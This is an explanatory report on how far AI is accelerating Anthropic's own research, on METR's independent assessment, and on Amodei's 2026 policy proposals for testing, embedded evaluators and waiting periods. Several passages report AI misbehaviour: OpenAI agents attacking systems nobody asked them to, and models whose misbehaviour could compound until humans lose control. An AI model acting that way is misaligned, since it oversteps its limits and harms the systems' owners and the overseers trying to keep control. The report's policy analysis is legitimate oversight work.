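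Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Some of the code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

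Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what eight times the code might be worth. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain per researcher at the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, since AI may write longer code for the same function and researchers may ask it for things of little value. A company's research speeds up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. One formula he used is:

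research output = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, researchers who work 2.8 times faster produce about 1.8 times as much research. They would have to work 3.5 times faster to double their output.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported that its data from a repeat of the experiment with newer tools was unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. It still thought the real speedup had probably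 grown. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, they reported median increases of three times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of such a survey. It wrote that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. A poll of 130 people addresses the sample size, but respondents may still misjudge their own speed.

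### Can Claude choose what to try next?

Anthropic's most interesting data concerns judgment. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

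The sample was selected for poor human choices, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of beating them. According to a footnote, the models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move. If both rates are taken at face value, roughly two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to have the better idea more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because each model faced the same decisions, though it still depends on Claude as the judge.

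In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which devised every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

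The result is impressive, but the problem suited the agents. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the 97% is weak evidence of how much the agents would have contributed to a real Claude model.

### Three possible futures

Anthropic considers three ways this could go. Progress could stall, perhaps for lack of chips, electricity or some new idea, but the company thinks this unlikely because none of its measurements has leveled off yet. AI could do most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results, the outcome Anthropic thinks the evidence supports. Or AI could take over development entirely. The supply of computing power would then determine the pace of progress, and the rare misbehavior of today's models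 could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Partly for this reason, Anthropic said it would expect to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

If people keep choosing the direction, they also limit the speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed. The job then takes 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would run only five times faster.

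Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so the company has added an automated Claude reviewer. In a test on past code, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Using AI to clear such bottlenecks also removes people from steps where they might have noticed a problem.

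### METR's estimate from inside the company

Anthropic chose all of these figures itself, and it had a financial interest in them, since figures showing how much engineering Claude can do also serve as advertising for Claude. When Anthropic published them, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was worth almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

METR published an outside estimate on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave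 it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. The evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

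Other analyses of the same index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that rivals might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than the public one. If so, it may rise faster partly because it measures what Anthropic's models are best at. Part of the gap also comes from models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

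Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But such models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they do not easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025. METR still thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

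The assessment's greatest weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose future access if it criticized redactions. The report is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

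The redactions matter because a doubling due to automation would meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In August the company's public risk report put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a true value above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

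This complicates the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates to impress investors. The August statement was consistent with the private estimate, but by Brinsa's account, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to call the speedup roughly twofold. A company that has tied safeguards to a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

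### Do computing power and judgment set a limit?

O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster researchers will soon have to wait for machines. They can write and debug an experiment in hours, but running it still takes chips, electricity and clean data.

That is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration will keep growing, but it does not count against the doubling itself, because METR measured the models that came out at the end, after any waiting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, even uses the shortage of computing power to argue that AI must be helping researchers enormously. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

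1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at this pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

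Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to her result. In Kwa's formula, however, a 3.5-fold gain is enough to double research output. Kwa left out the first and third of her steps, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between them shows how much any figure for researchers depends on the model used to calculate it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that companies also use computing power for experiments. Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more of it as its researchers got faster. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. AI could still have started the process, since the extra chips would be a response to faster researchers. He concludes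 that rules limiting computing power for research would be more effective than one would expect from the 80% figure.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so no one has publicly answered O'Shei's objection in detail.

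Judgment is the other possible limit. Favaro and Clark themselves raise the objection that if choosing the right problems matters most, Claude is only a capable assistant. They reply, as Clark had in May, that most progress is incremental. Even if Claude never learns to choose well, they argue, people can spend their time setting direction, which they estimate is a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speedup before human judgment became the limit. But that share may grow. Anthropic admits that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them.

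They also suggest that judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, like explaining jokes. Their main evidence is the 129 research decisions, but the 127 others are a reason to think AI has some way to go. METR also found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace without that ability, but Amodei's and Clark's forecasts depend on it.

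## June to December 2026: from mandatory testing to a legal waiting period

The June report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which published Anthropic's internal data, ended by asking whether the world could slow AI down if it wanted to. Later that month Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Two more essays followed in September and November, each asking for more than the one before.

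### A pause on one condition

Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI to give society more time "would likely be a good thing". But they shared the worry behind Anthropic's February policy change, that a slowdown by careful companies alone could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic therefore expected to slow down or temporarily pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company said the world should have the option of a pause. It did not call for one, despite the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

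Verification is the hard part of a pause. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Arms control treaties have managed something similar for missiles, but a missile silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, while a training run uses the same chips and electricity as ordinary computing and so is far easier to hide. The incentive to cheat is also very strong, because anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark note that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and they think AI leaves much less time.

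Anthropic committed itself to little, because its condition depends on systems that don't yet exist. Favaro and Clark didn't propose a law, but they promised that The Anthropic Institute would research verification and organize talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies. They also wanted people outside the industry involved in the decision.

### Mandatory tests and the power to block a model

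Amodei's June essay was about what governments could do without such an agreement. He thought Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software vulnerabilities had proved that the risks were real, so transparency alone was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted outside experts to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

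Anthropic's legislative proposal describes how this could work:

1. The developer tests its models for all four risks and publishes a risk report at least every six months. The report has to cover any model used only inside the company that is substantially riskier than the ones it sells.
2. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the most capable models, and publishes a review that says whether it disagrees with the company.
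3. A government agency looks for four kinds of violation: missing documents, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
4. If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict a model already in use.

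Anthropic also suggested ways to stop a government from using these powers against companies it dislikes. The agency might have to win a lawsuit before imposing a remedy, though temporary orders would be available in emergencies. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal to a court quickly. Under another option, the agency could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

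This last safeguard would make political abuse harder, but it would also give the evaluator most of the power. If the developer and its evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic recognized that companies might look for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. But these were optional additions, and Anthropic admitted that a mature evaluation industry did not yet exist.

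Amodei took a firmer position than his company. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards, while the company's proposal lists options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter approach. He also warned that AI might soon look less like an airplane and more like nuclear material, in which case these rules would be too weak.

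The proposal would close one gap in how California's SB 53 treats AI that builds AI, by requiring developers to assess automated research as a separate risk. It would leave another gap partly open, because Anthropic did not specify whether the power to block "deployment" would cover a model used only by its developer's own researchers.

### The September essay

Three months later, Amodei also no longer considered testing enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said they could continue training but should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it was.

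Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gave no calculation for that forecast.

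Amodei thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

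His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Banks already work under a similar system of resident supervisors.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
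- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, he suggested starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately. Amodei said the evaluators could publish without the company's editorial control, but the redactions in METR's November report show that this freedom had limits.

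The essay came out the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed Amodei's plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was more critical. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the strength of it. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei was not proposing pure self-regulation, since he had wanted governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, but until they did, the plan depended on companies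 like his.

On September 29 the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so a company that ignores it risks little beyond criticism.

### The November proposals

On November 30 Amodei outlined a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* has five principles, most of which Lifland quotes at length:

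1. A developer assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full RSI.
5. The government paces the frontier more generally, by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

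The power to block covers internal training and use, which the June proposal had left open. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature.

The speed limit is the new idea. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. During the wait, evaluators could examine the model before it could influence its successor.

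Much depends on how the law defines "significantly", since a company could try to avoid the wait by introducing many small improvements, none large enough to count. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful. Inspectors could probably enforce the waiting period only from inside the company, so it would require the embedded evaluators.

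Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. The June proposal had already opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as Anthropic's. He would also keep existing liability. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. This goes beyond Anthropic's 2024 position, which proposed liability largely in place of strict rules.

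### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. It covers each model that, in the company's judgment, "advances the frontier", and Amodei calls it an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors. Amodei said the period might get longer, and that even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to help develop the next one.

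The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. Amodei promised a longer delay if the results were still unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

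Anthropic's CEO wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This fairly describes the commercial cost, but the effect on AI progress may be tiny.

### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, tested the measures in its model of how AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), who are outside the group, used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

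| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep improving their methods, which will benefit the model they start in January.

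The waiting period slows research more because it weakens the AI that researchers can use. They can still continue with the best model already cleared for research, which is only slightly behind. The total delay can be longer than the waiting period because each generation of models is developed with weaker AI help than it would otherwise have had, and the losses add up.

Lifland calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous. He assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which closes the loophole in "significantly". For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. All the numbers are medians of very wide ranges. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their rough agreement does not confirm either.

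Even so, the estimates fall well short of Amodei's goal. He hopes for one or two extra years, while Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, and his fifth principle could add much more time if the government actually blocked unsafe models. But the waiting period is the only part of the plan with a specific number, and it is too short for the purpose he gave in September. Amodei justifies it better when he compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

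### The case for going further

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Such a cap would slow the research directly and not require officials to judge whether a particular model is safe. He also wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

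The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects this to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he doubts a domestic slowdown can be enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the field to set a good example makes its rivals race faster, and that the example is still badly inadequate.

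On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the promise to pause that the company had dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The six-week delay, announced 12 days later, partly answers this criticism by showing that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone, but the company still decides when to do so and for how long.

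### China and unilateral action

Amodei answers demands for a pause mostly by pointing to China. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A week later he was more open to the idea. In a post on X on December 6, he said the American industry should not pause unless China joined. He thought the chances of that were "very low" but said "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He considered a global slowdown more realistic, saying that export and security controls would hold China back and that China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's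 power.

This is closer to what Favaro and Clark had written in June. They thought one lab pausing alone would change who was ahead without creating the wider deliberation the world needs. That is a good argument against an indefinite pause by one company or country, but a weaker one against Lifland's plan, in which the whole American industry would pause for a limited time and resume if negotiations failed, losing only part of its lead.

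Amodei also has to persuade people who oppose any slowdown because they fear China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and he backs three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. By restraining China, export controls help make a slowdown feasible. They may also make China less willing to cooperate, although the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

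Jensen Huang, the head of chip designer Nvidia, is his most prominent opponent here. The two men have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and in early December Huang was due to put his case to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia makes the kind of chips Amodei wants to keep out of China, so Huang has an obvious commercial interest. Anthropic has one too, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. In June, Amodei rejected the common view that America should spread its AI technology around the world as it would any other export. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

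The Trump administration has moved somewhat toward oversight, and in June Amodei thanked it for an executive order that gave the government a slightly larger role. But the administration's September accord was voluntary, and Axios reported in June that the White House and members of Congress were renewing their effort to block state AI laws. Amodei's proposed federal floor would leave most of those laws in place.

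### The bills in Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and lawmakers have already drafted much of what Amodei wants. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in early December. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and would keep stronger state laws in place. This matches Amodei's requests for government testing, the power to block models, and minimum federal standards.

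The bills differ in other respects. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That rule alone would not stop a company from using the model internally, before release, to help build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the November essay. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas Amodei had suggested independent groups such as METR. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which may be stricter than the reasonable-care standard he favors. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a broader power than a waiting period.

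President Trump would still have to sign any of these bills, or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, six months after the latest date in Amodei's forecast for AI that can build the next generation by itself.
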